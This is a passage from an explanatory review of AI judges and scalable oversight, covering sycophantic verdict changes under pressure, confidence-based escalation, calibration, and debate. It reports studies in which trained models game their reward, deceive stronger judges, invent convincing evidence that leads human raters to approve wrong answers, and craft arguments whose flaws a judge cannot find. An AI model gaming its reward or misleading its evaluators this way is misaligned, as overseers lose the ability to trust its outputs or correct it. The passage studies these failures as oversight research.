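The first two instructions mostly made models favor their own answers. A confident group looks the same whether it is right or wrong, so such an instruction can't help a model tell the difference. Working through a mathematics or physics problem gives the model evidence of its own. The models gave their first answers without reasoning, so part of the improvement might have appeared even without the group. On a set of hard science questions, which these models could rarely solve, reasoning increased resistance but reduced receptivity, as the other instructions did.

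The models also gave in more on subjects they knew less well. Across 57 subjects, the correlation between accuracy and giving in to a wrong group was −0.92. One would expect this from models that weigh other opinions against their own knowledge, but it doesn't show that they give those opinions the right weight.

The trade-off may be easier to avoid when a system can separate pressure from evidence. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) describes a method in which a model identifies the pressure and the evidence in its prompt, then attends less to the pressure and more to the evidence. Averaged over five models, the method reduced agreement with unsupported claims by 18.8 points compared with the strongest alternative. It also increased warranted changes by 5.5 points when the prompt contained both pressure and evidence.

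### When a bare challenge helps

The question "Are you sure?" is not in itself a reason for a judge to change its verdict, but it can lead the judge to recalculate, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 often did, and the new calculation may provide a reason. Lee (2026) found in *Room to Reconsider* that the result of a challenge depends on how much a model can write before it answers again. When limited to 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers after a bare challenge and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. When allowed 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%.

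Lee also gives a rule for when such challenges help. If a is the model's accuracy before the challenge, c the share of wrong answers it corrects and k the share of right answers it abandons, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

The challenge raises accuracy when a is below c/(c + k). With long replies, that limit was 76% for Qwen3-4B, which started at 66% accuracy and gained 5.7 points. With short replies, the limit was 59%, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points. A judge that was right 90% of the time and had the long-reply rates would lose about 8 points. The rates change with the task. On easier science questions, the same model started at 85.9% and still gained 3.9 points, because it abandoned only 3.6% of its right answers. Lee tested only small models on multiple-choice questions, so the rule is more likely than the rates to carry over to judges.

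### Whether models are easier to mislead than to correct

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) conclude in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* that wrong opinions affect models more than right ones do. Four small open models answered questions, saw the answers of six simulated peers and answered again. When all the peers agreed on a wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers, up from 15.6% when the peers disagreed among themselves. When all the peers agreed on the right answer, the models corrected 51.5% of their mistakes, up from 32.7%, a smaller increase.

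Qu and colleagues point out that the questions a model got wrong were probably harder, which may explain part of the gap. The comparison condition, in which the peers disagreed, probably explains some of it too. Three peers gave the right answer, and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The right answer was already ahead, so switching to a unanimous right answer was a smaller change than switching to a unanimous wrong one.

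Hussain and Nielbo's results, which use the models' answers without any peers as the starting point, go the other way:

| Questions | Right answers dropped for the group's wrong one | Wrong answers corrected by the group |
|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 22.8% | 59.6% |
| Hard science (GPQA) | 54.8% | 70.0% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 71.0% | 94.3% |

Equal pressure on every answer would produce this pattern if models' right answers are harder to change than their wrong ones. The models were also larger than those in Qu and colleagues' experiment, which may explain some of the difference.

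One comparison from Qu and colleagues avoids both problems because it uses only questions the models first got wrong. The models switched to the right answer 51.5% of the time when all the peers gave it, and to a new wrong answer 56.8% of the time when all the peers gave that. Agreement among the peers had a large effect, and whether they were right made little difference. The balance of harm and benefit therefore depends mainly on how often the peers are right and, as with judges under pushback, on how many of the model's initial answers were right.

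### Cases with no settled truth

When competent people disagree and no fact would settle the matter, nobody can score a changed verdict as right or wrong. The fair standard is that the verdict should stay the same when only irrelevant details change. New facts about the case can still justify changing it. For example, a judge that rules against a blunt reply to a grieving person could reasonably change its verdict if told that the person had asked for frankness.

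*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) applies this standard by describing the same dispute twice, once in the first person as the user's own and once in the third person. A judge fails the test if it sides with the narrator only when the narrator is the user, whichever side has the better case. Instructing Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash to be more receptive made them more receptive in conversation, but it also shifted their judgments toward the user.

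When a contested question is about what people think, one person's opinion can still be evidence, but it is only one opinion. Suppose a judge's estimate is based on 100 people who split evenly over whether a post is offensive. One more person's view should move that estimate from 50% to about 50.5%. A judge that puts the chance that a proof is correct at 50% because it can't follow the proof should give much more weight to a mathematician who can. Although both judges are equally uncertain, a similar objection should move the second far more than the first.

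It can be hard to say which details are irrelevant. In one test from *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Claude Sonnet 5's support for a user's personal choice fell from 85% to 30% when the user's mood turned from joy to despair. Support was 72% at the same point in conversations where the user had been in despair throughout. A sudden change of mood might be a good reason to doubt a decision, or it might be irrelevant, and an experimenter has to decide which before counting the drop in support as a fault.

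## Using uncertainty to decide which verdicts to trust

If borderline verdicts are the easiest to change, a system could accept a judge's clear verdicts and send the rest to people. Researchers call this selective evaluation. It depends on a good measure of the judge's confidence, and it can't protect clear verdicts from influences strong enough to change them.

### Setting the threshold

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, gave this approach a statistical guarantee for judges that compare two answers. The operator first decides how many of the accepted verdicts may disagree with the majority of human raters, say 10%, and then follows these steps:

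1. Collect items that people have already labeled. Jung and colleagues mostly used 500.
2. Run the judge on each item and record its verdict and its confidence.
3. Start with a very high confidence threshold and count the errors among the verdicts above it.
4. Lower the threshold gradually, and stop before the true error rate could plausibly exceed 10%.
5. On new items, accept the verdicts above the threshold and pass the others to a stronger model or a person.

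Step 4 uses an exact test. Suppose 100 labeled verdicts are above the threshold. If the true error rate were 10%, the judge would make five errors or fewer 5.8% of the time, and six or fewer 11.7% of the time. An operator who accepts a 10% risk of setting the threshold too low can therefore allow five errors but not six. Even if the judge makes no errors, the operator needs at least 22 labeled verdicts above the threshold.

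In Jung and colleagues' system, a small model judged first and passed the items it was unsure about to GPT-3.5 and then to GPT-4. On real chatbot conversations, GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement, the system gave verdicts on 63% of the items and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Accepting GPT-4's verdicts whenever its confidence was at least 85% almost never met the target, because GPT-4 was overconfident.

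The guarantee covers the average error among accepted verdicts, so any single verdict may still be wrong, and it counts disagreement with the human majority as error. It also assumes that the labeled items come from the same population as the new ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by setting thresholds on answers from some chatbots and applying them to answers from others, and the system still met its targets more than 90% of the time. New items written to sway the judge violate the assumption more seriously. If the labeled items contain no such text, the operator can't learn from them how often it sways the judge.

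*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a less demanding test. With 100 accepted verdicts and a 10% limit, it allows nine errors instead of five. But the limit holds only on average over many sets of labeled items, so the error rate at any one threshold may exceed it. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B.

| Benchmark | Errors when the judge rules on everything | Share of verdicts accepted with a 10% limit | Errors among accepted verdicts |
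|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 24.5% | 54.3% | 9.8% |
| RewardBench | 13.4% | 93.5% | 9.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 19.8% | 58.3% | 9.9% |

Other recent work extends the method. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) covers choices among more than two candidates, and *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) trains a system to rank verdicts by confidence. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), Badshah, Emami and Sajjad let an uncertain judge search the web and try again before abstaining. With a 20% error limit, one judge could rule on about 45% of answers to a set of trivia questions without searching. Searching helps when the judge lacks a fact, but it can't settle a dispute about what "hate speech" means, and the pages it finds may be misleading.

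### What escalation can prevent

Suppose 1,000 verdicts come under the same pressure. The judge is uncertain about 200 of them, which flip 40% of the time, and certain about 800, which flip 10% of the time. Without review, 80 verdicts flip in each group.

| Verdicts that people review | Flips prevented | Flips left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 160 |
| 200 chosen at random | 32 | 128 |
| All 200 uncertain ones | 80 | 80 |
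| 140 uncertain and 60 certain | 62 | 98 |
| All 200 uncertain ones and 400 certain | 120 | 40 |

Escalating every uncertain case prevents half the flips and takes a fifth of the work of reviewing every case. The other 80 flips are among verdicts that the system accepts without review. Preventing half of those flips would take another 400 reviews.

The fourth row uses an imperfect measure of confidence. It labels 60 certain verdicts as uncertain and misses 60 uncertain ones, so the same 200 reviews prevent only 62 flips. The example also assumes that the pressure doesn't affect the reviewers. If it changed 15% of their verdicts, 30 flips would return.

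### Comparing measures of confidence

A useful measure of confidence must rank right verdicts above wrong ones. The standard score for this is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Badshah and colleagues compared five measures on the same judge, Qwen2.5 14B:

| Measure | Ranking, MT-Bench | Ranking, RewardBench | Ranking, Chatbot Arena | Calibration error, MT-Bench |
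|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Token probability | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Same verdict in both orders | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Probability averaged over both orders | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Simulated annotators | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

Stated confidence had the smallest calibration error, but ranking verdicts by it worked no better than guessing, so no threshold could separate right verdicts from wrong ones.

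Averaging over both orders worked best because it exposes position bias. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 95% chance of being better when A comes first and a 15% chance when A comes second. The judge seems confident each time, but the average is 55%, so the system treats the case as uncertain. The method requires two runs and access to token probabilities.

For their own measure, "simulated annotators", Jung and colleagues prompt the judge several times, each time with examples of a different person's choices, and average the results. In their test on GPT-4, it scored 0.72 for ranking, against 0.64 for token probability and 0.55 for stated confidence. But it did worse than token probability in Badshah and colleagues' comparison. Each team tested its own measure against others, on different judges, so the order of the best measures is less certain than the finding that stated confidence is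 weak.

Jung and colleagues also sampled several lines of reasoning for each item and measured how much the conclusions varied. This took more computation and mostly performed about as well as token probability and stated confidence. Repeated sampling also can't detect an error that the judge makes every time. Still, it may be the better choice when the judge reasons before its verdict, because token probabilities then show little uncertainty. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that when GPT-4o chose between two answers on RewardBench, reasoning first reduced the spread of its token probabilities from 0.065 to 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1.

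Comparing different models' verdicts can reveal some errors that one model would repeat. In *Jagged Judges*, agreement among models predicted flips better than a single judge's consistency did. But models can share mistakes. If three judges each get 10% of items wrong and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on only 0.1%. If half of each judge's errors come from a shared gap in knowledge, all three will be wrong on at least 5%, and those verdicts will look trustworthy because the judges agree.

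### Calibration on new tasks

AI judges are often overconfident. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports calibration errors of 39 to 47 percentage points for GPT-4o and 57 to 67 for GPT-4.1-nano, depending on how confidence is measured. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence, but were right much less often than that.

An operator can correct overconfidence with a few labeled items. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of every confidence score by the same number. Dividing by 2 turns a confidence of 95% into 81%. Scaling keeps the verdicts in the same order, so it can't fix a confidence measure that is no better than guessing at ranking correct verdicts above wrong ones.

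A correction that works on one task may fail on another. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested 13 judges on eight kinds of task, including mathematics, summaries and computer code. A correction fitted on a different task did harm in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for temperature scaling fitted on 16 labeled items from the new task. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration on a new task from unlabeled items alone, unless it makes assumptions about how the tasks are related.

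The judges' uncorrected confidence scores were poor. Afrin and Shihab measured the squared difference between a judge's stated confidence that an answer was correct and the truth, counted as 1 if it was correct and 0 if not. The eight judges in the main experiment, all small open models, averaged 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. Stronger judges may do better, but an operator would need labels from the task to know.

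### Confidence after manipulation

An influence can change a judge's confidence along with its verdict. Suppose a system accepts only verdicts that have at least 80% confidence, and an influence lowers the log-odds of a pass by a fixed amount.

| Probability of a pass before | Push | Probability of a pass after | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3 | 0.31 | Sends the case to a person |
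| 0.90 | 5 | 0.06 | Accepts a fail |
| 0.60 | 2 | 0.17 | Accepts a fail |

In the first row, the push reverses the verdict but leaves the judge unsure, so the system escalates the case. If the system would have accepted the original verdict, it takes a push of at least 2.8 to get the opposite verdict accepted. In the last row, though, the push leaves the judge 83% confident of the opposite verdict, and the system accepts it. The system would have escalated this case if it had measured confidence before the push.

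Experiments have found both that manipulation lowers a model's confidence and that it can leave the model more confident in a wrong answer. In *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026), manipulation that moved a judge's verdict mostly lowered its confidence too, so those cases still went to review. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to persuade Llama 3.1 8B to change its answers to factual questions, and the calibration error of its answer probabilities rose by 10 to 20 percentage points. In 23.7% of the conversations where the model became more confident, it switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

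The result may depend on how researchers measure confidence. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tracked four measures while Qwen2.5 7B answered trivia questions. The user disputed each answer and suggested a wrong one. The table shows how well each measure ranked right answers above wrong ones.

| Measure | Before the message | After the message |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.85 | 0.63 |
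| Classifier reading the model's internal activity | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Probability of "true" when asked if the answer is true | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Two of the best measures lost most of their usefulness after a single message. The last one stayed useful, and it fell sharply when the model moved from a right answer to a wrong one. This makes it promising for judges, but these figures come from one small model that was answering 195 questions rather than judging work. Stated confidence became better at ranking, but was still about 30 points too low on average.

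Earlier results were more encouraging. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, found that when users suggested wrong answers, four models became 21 to 45 percentage points less accurate at forecasting how conversations would end. Yet estimates of whether the models were right mostly became more accurate. This may be partly because such estimates are easier to get right when nearly every answer is wrong, since "probably wrong" is then almost always correct. The improvement was largest when the users' suggestions were all right or all wrong, as would be expected if this explanation is correct.

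Sicilia and colleagues also fitted their estimates on labeled examples that included users' suggestions. Their best method accounted for whether the user had made a suggestion and how confident the user claimed to be. An operator who knows what kind of influence to expect could do the same for a judge, but a correction fitted to one kind of message may not work for another.

### Measuring uncertainty before exposure

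It is safer to measure confidence before the judge sees the influence. This is easy with pushback, because the judge has already given a verdict. The system can record how divided the judge's answers were at that point and send the case to a person if an author later disputes a close verdict. The judge can still consider the author's new evidence but no longer decides alone whether the case needs review.

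An operator can also run the judge without showing it an old score, the author's name or a claim about what most people prefer. If an answer comes with a written explanation, the judge can assess the answer alone first. If its assessment changes a lot after it reads the explanation, that is a reason to review the verdict, even if the judge is now confident.

This becomes harder when the persuasive text is part of the work. A system could delete a line at the top of an essay that says three professors have checked it, but the judge has to assess the essay's arguments. A proof without its explanations may be impossible to follow. Comments in a program can mislead a reviewer, but they also help people understand the code, so good comments are part of its quality. In such cases the system has no earlier, unaffected verdict to measure. The operator could remove only claims about the author or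 the grading, but someone would have to identify those claims, and a model given that task could also be misled.

### Ties, abstentions and contested cases

Judges often have to choose A or B, or yes or no. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that forced choices can't reveal how often the two options are tied. Suppose A wins 60% of forced choices. The true verdicts could be 60% for A and 40% for B, or they could be 30% for A, 20% for B and 50% ties, if the judge picks A in 60% of the ties. Both cases produce the same recorded choices, so collecting more of them wouldn't show which is true.

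Allowing ties solves this problem, but some ties occur only because the scale is coarse. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o score each answer on its own from 1 to 9, without writing out its reasoning. When they compared each answer's most probable score, 17% of the pairs on RewardBench were tied. Averaging the scores, weighted by their token probabilities, still picked the better answer in 72% of those ties, so the judge had a slight but useful preference that was lost when only the most probable score was used.

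A tie also differs from an abstention, in which the judge declines to assess the two essays instead of finding them equal. Neither may be enough when the verdict depends on a contested term. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT in 2023 to find library books that a state law had banned for containing "sex acts". They point out that the Bible is a borderline case, and that a yes-or-no verdict hides this from the reader. A short account of the arguments on each side would be more useful.

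Gur-Arieh and colleagues also warn that many models may interpret an ambiguous term the same way. A system that measures confidence by agreement among models would treat their verdict as clear and never send the case to a person.

The published guarantees are of limited help with such cases. Badshah and colleagues removed ties from their data before testing *SCOPE*, so its error rates apply only to pairs where the human label favored one answer, and in practice nobody can remove the ties in advance.

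What a system does when its judge abstains also matters. If a moderation system leaves a post up until a person reviews it, the author can benefit from making the judge unsure, while critics of the post can benefit if the system hides it in the meantime. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) has the judge return both candidates when it is unsure, which suits a system that can use two answers but not one that must pass or fail an essay.

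### The limits of human review

Strict limits on error leave reviewers with many pairs to judge. In Badshah and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.1 70B left 46% of the MT-Bench pairs undecided with a 10% limit and 93% with a 5% limit.

Letting a model abstain can also discard many good answers. Tran took 81 questions that Qwen2.5 7B got wrong twice and 114 that it got right twice, then told it to abstain if it wasn't confident. It abstained on 94% of the first group and 62% of the second. That left only about 48 of the 195 questions answered, nearly all from the group it had got right before. If the rest had gone to reviewers, they would have received about 71 questions the model had got right before, along with 76 it had got wrong.

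Reviewers also receive the cases on which people disagree most. Jung and colleagues collected several human opinions on each of the chatbot comparisons they studied. On average, 90.2% of raters sided with the majority on comparisons that the system accepted, and 81.5% on those it declined. A single reviewer would therefore disagree with the majority on about 18% of the declined cases. A majority vote among three reviewers would reduce this to about 9% if their errors were independent, but would triple the work.

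Studies of selective evaluation often leave out the human review. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, for example, Badshah and colleagues marked cases for human review but didn't carry out the reviews. Their error rates apply only to the verdicts that the system accepted, while the error rate of the whole process also depends on the reviewers.

Those reviewers may be open to the same influences, since people also tend to follow irrelevant cues when the evidence is mixed. A reviewer who reads the author's complaint and the judge's revised verdict before looking at the work has been exposed to the same cues as the judge. Where possible, reviewers should therefore reach a first verdict from the work alone before reading the complaint.

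## Oversight of tasks that are hard to judge

Sending uncertain verdicts to people helps only if they can judge the work better than the AI judge can. They may not be able to do so for a long proof, a large program or a research plan. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI on work that the supervisor can't easily check. AI judges matter most for such work because a developer who had the correct answers would simply train on those, as *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) points out.

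On hard tasks the judge has weak evidence, so many of its verdicts will be close. Mistakes on close pairs do little harm to a ranking, but they can do more harm when the verdicts serve as rewards in training, because the model is rewarded every time it uses a cue that reliably wins close calls. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score by exploiting scoring errors instead of doing the task better.

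### How selection favors persuasion

Persuasion gains more from selection on hard tasks even if the judge is equally open to it on every task. Suppose the judge's score for an answer is

S = Q + P

where Q is a signal of the answer's quality and P is the effect of persuasive presentation. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the score in a similar way, with a term for random noise. Assume that Q and P are independent and follow normal distributions with an average of zero, and call their standard deviations σ_Q and σ_P.

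The developer keeps the answer with the highest score. For normal variables, the expected value of P for an answer with score s is s × Cov(P, S) / Var(S). Because P is independent of Q, the covariance is σ_P² and the variance is σ_Q² + σ_P². Persuasion therefore supplies this share of a selected answer's expected advantage in score:

share = σ_P² / (σ_Q² + σ_P²)

The share does not depend on how many answers the developer chooses from. If σ_Q is 1 and σ_P is 0.5, the share is 0.25/1.25, or 20%. If the task is harder to judge and σ_Q shrinks to 0.3 while σ_P stays the same, the share rises to 0.25/0.34, or about 74%.

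| Task | σ_Q | σ_P | Persuasion's share of the advantage | Gain in quality, best of 10 | Gain in persuasiveness, best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier to judge | 1 | 0.5 | 20% | 1.38 | 0.69 |
| Harder to judge | 0.3 | 0.5 | 74% | 0.79 | 1.32 |

The last two columns show how far the best-scored of ten answers exceeds the average answer, in standard deviations. They assume that real quality varies as much among answers to the harder task as among answers to the easier one, but that the judge's scores reflect those differences less. On the harder task, the best-scored answer is still better than average, but it stands out more for its persuasiveness.

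Random noise in the score would reduce both gains without changing the ratio of persuasion to quality in the advantage. The assumption that quality and persuasiveness are independent matters more. If good answers are also easier to argue for, selecting persuasive answers also tends to select better ones. A correlation of 0.5 would raise the gain in quality on the harder task from 0.79 to 1.21. If persuasive answers tend to be worse, selection lowers quality when the correlation is below −σ_Q/σ_P. This threshold is −0.6 on the harder task. On the easier task it is −2, and correlations can't be below −1, so selection there always improves quality.

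Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* tested this kind of selection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote many answers to each question, and a weaker judge model scored them. On programming problems, picking the top-scored answer from a larger set raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy, which couldn't happen if quality and persuasion were independent. On visual puzzles, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 points. The experiment had only 28 questions in three domains, so it shows both outcomes are possible but not how common each is.

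Training repeats the selection thousands of times, and the model can also discover new ways to persuade. Wang and colleagues added a bonus to the judge's score when an answer had a feature known to be irrelevant, such as particular words or self-praise. In six of eight set-ups, the model learned to produce the feature, while its score without the bonus leveled off or fell. It generally learned sooner when the feature had appeared more often in good answers at the start. A model can therefore be quickest to substitute a feature for quality when the two initially occur together.

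### People misled after training on approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found this problem with human judges. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model usually learns to predict people's approval, and the developer trains a language model to score highly on it. Wen and colleagues trained small models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. They rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, which resembled the way people checked code. People then had 3 minutes to assess each answer and 10 minutes to assess each program.

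| Task | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on ratings for the same task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward based on general chatbot preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the difference between them reflects how convincing the wrong answers were. Training raised the log-odds of approving a wrong answer by about 1.0 on the questions and 0.8 on the programs.

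The trained models invented more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. Their faulty programs were harder to read, yet passed the few tests that people wrote for them. People tried at least as hard with the trained models, and spent slightly longer on their programs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the flawed reward is a more likely cause than the training method. People with more time might have caught more errors, but developers often collect ratings from people who spend only a minute or so on each.

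### Training against AI judges

An AI judge can reward bad answers even when it has the correct one. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run that collapsed because the judge kept rewarding answers with almost no content, although it had a reference solution to compare them with. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found that models exploited their judges only on problems the models could rarely solve. This finding concerns how hard the problems were for the models, not how uncertain the judges were about the answers.

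Medicine and science offer a test closer to real oversight, because no program can check a full answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to satisfy rubrics in both subjects. The judge was either GPT-4o mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, the researchers asked three frontier models to check the rubric points the trained model had newly earned. The table shows the share that all three rejected.

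| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Some of the rise under the weaker judge, GPT-4o mini, would occur without any exploitation, because the judge's random errors make up more of a model's new points once the model stops improving. But the model trained under GPT-4o mini also got worse on a separate medical benchmark. Its score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement, while the model trained under the stronger judge kept improving.

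Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, didn't state the required point, or merely covered the right topic. GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these errors as the other judge. A judge that can't verify a specific claim may accept anything that resembles it, and training then produces more answers that only resemble the correct one.

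A stronger judge also didn't guarantee better answers overall. When frontier models graded by the rubric, they preferred the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as its judge to the original model, but without the rubric they preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. The judge could apply every criterion correctly and still reward worse answers, because the rubric left out some of what matters.

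Researchers often detect reward hacking by comparing the judge used in training with a stronger one, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does. This comparison misses any weakness that the two judges share. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models under small judges and used a larger one as the standard. When the small judges didn't reason before scoring, the models' scores from the larger judge soon fell. When the small judges did reason, some models also scored highly with the larger judge, but by deceiving it. One of these deceptive models, based on the small Llama 3.1 8B, won about 90% of creative writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on a public benchmark that used yet another judge.

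### Debate with a weaker judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI models argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or a model, decides who is right. Each debater gains by exposing the other's errors. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend against a capable opponent than a true one, so the more persuasive answer tends to be the true one.

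*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this on questions about science fiction stories. The debaters could read the story but the judge couldn't, though a tool checked whether the debaters' quotations were genuine. In the comparison condition, consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

| Help for the judge | Accuracy of human judges | Accuracy of AI judges |
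|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Debaters were more persuasive when they had the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters, so the judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. Gullible judges may explain part of this difference. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* mentions an earlier AI judge that accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. If half the consultants argue for a wrong answer, such a judge is right only about half the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a follow-up, used a better-calibrated judge and still found that stronger debaters made it more accurate.

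Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right. The judges in their experiments lacked only the text. A judge that has all the evidence but can't follow it needs a different kind of help, which debate has been less successful at providing. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and others tried debate with judges weaker than the debaters, on mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that the gains over consultancy were smaller than in the experiments with hidden texts.

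Elasky and colleagues tested when debate helps a judge that can see everything. In consultancy, one model proposed and defended an answer, and debate added a critic that agreed or disagreed. The table shows how much debate changed the judge's F1 score, which measures how well it identified right and wrong answers, compared with consultancy.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change with debate (points) |
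|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Visual puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B and 20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes are too small to distinguish from zero. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The benefit came mainly from the critic's first statement, and removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

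Experiments on people are more encouraging, though the judges were still often wrong. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy had no measurable benefit. People who were less confident at the start gained more, so being easier to sway helped them when they heard both sides.

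The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. In one test, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both judges started with much higher accuracy than the people did, so they had fewer wrong answers for debate to correct and more right answers that it could change.

The weakest judges may be more accurate when models cooperate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judges were on average 6.3% more accurate with this method than with debate, but two groups of stronger judges were 3.7% and 2.8% less accurate.

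### Training models to debate

Debate was originally proposed as a training method, and during training a model has thousands of attempts to find the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics with a weaker judge. In the baseline, the judge saw only the model's solution. In debate, a copy of the model first criticized the solution and earned more reward the less the judge approved of it. In both conditions, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress. In a third condition, they rewarded correct answers directly.

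| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. Its larger benefit was that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. With the judge alone, accuracy fell after the peak while rewards kept rising, and nearly all solutions came to include comments that imitated the judge or the critic. Staying near the peak matters because a developer who can't measure accuracy doesn't know when to stop training.

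The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques became long and it won almost every time, because the judge favored length. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, also saw a critic exploit the judge in an experiment without a word limit. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones, yet the model's solutions kept improving. Training may still have rewarded improvement, since the judge was more likely to accept better solutions despite the attacks.

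Kenton and colleagues trained a critic that learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. A capable critic may therefore detect that a solution is wrong and still fail to persuade a weak judge, which limits how much debate can achieve even when both sides are honest.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

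The problem of obfuscated arguments, which Beth Barnes described in 2020, is an older objection that would apply even to a judge that reasons carefully and ignores presentation. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) explains that a dishonest debater can break a false claim into smaller claims so that the error lies in one that is easy to state but extremely hard to refute.

Suppose a false proof has 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and the honest debater can't tell which. The debaters have time to examine only one step. If the honest debater challenges a step at random, it has a 1% chance of finding the error. Otherwise the step holds up and the false proof appears to survive. The judge can't solve this by distrusting every long proof, because it would then reject the sound ones too.

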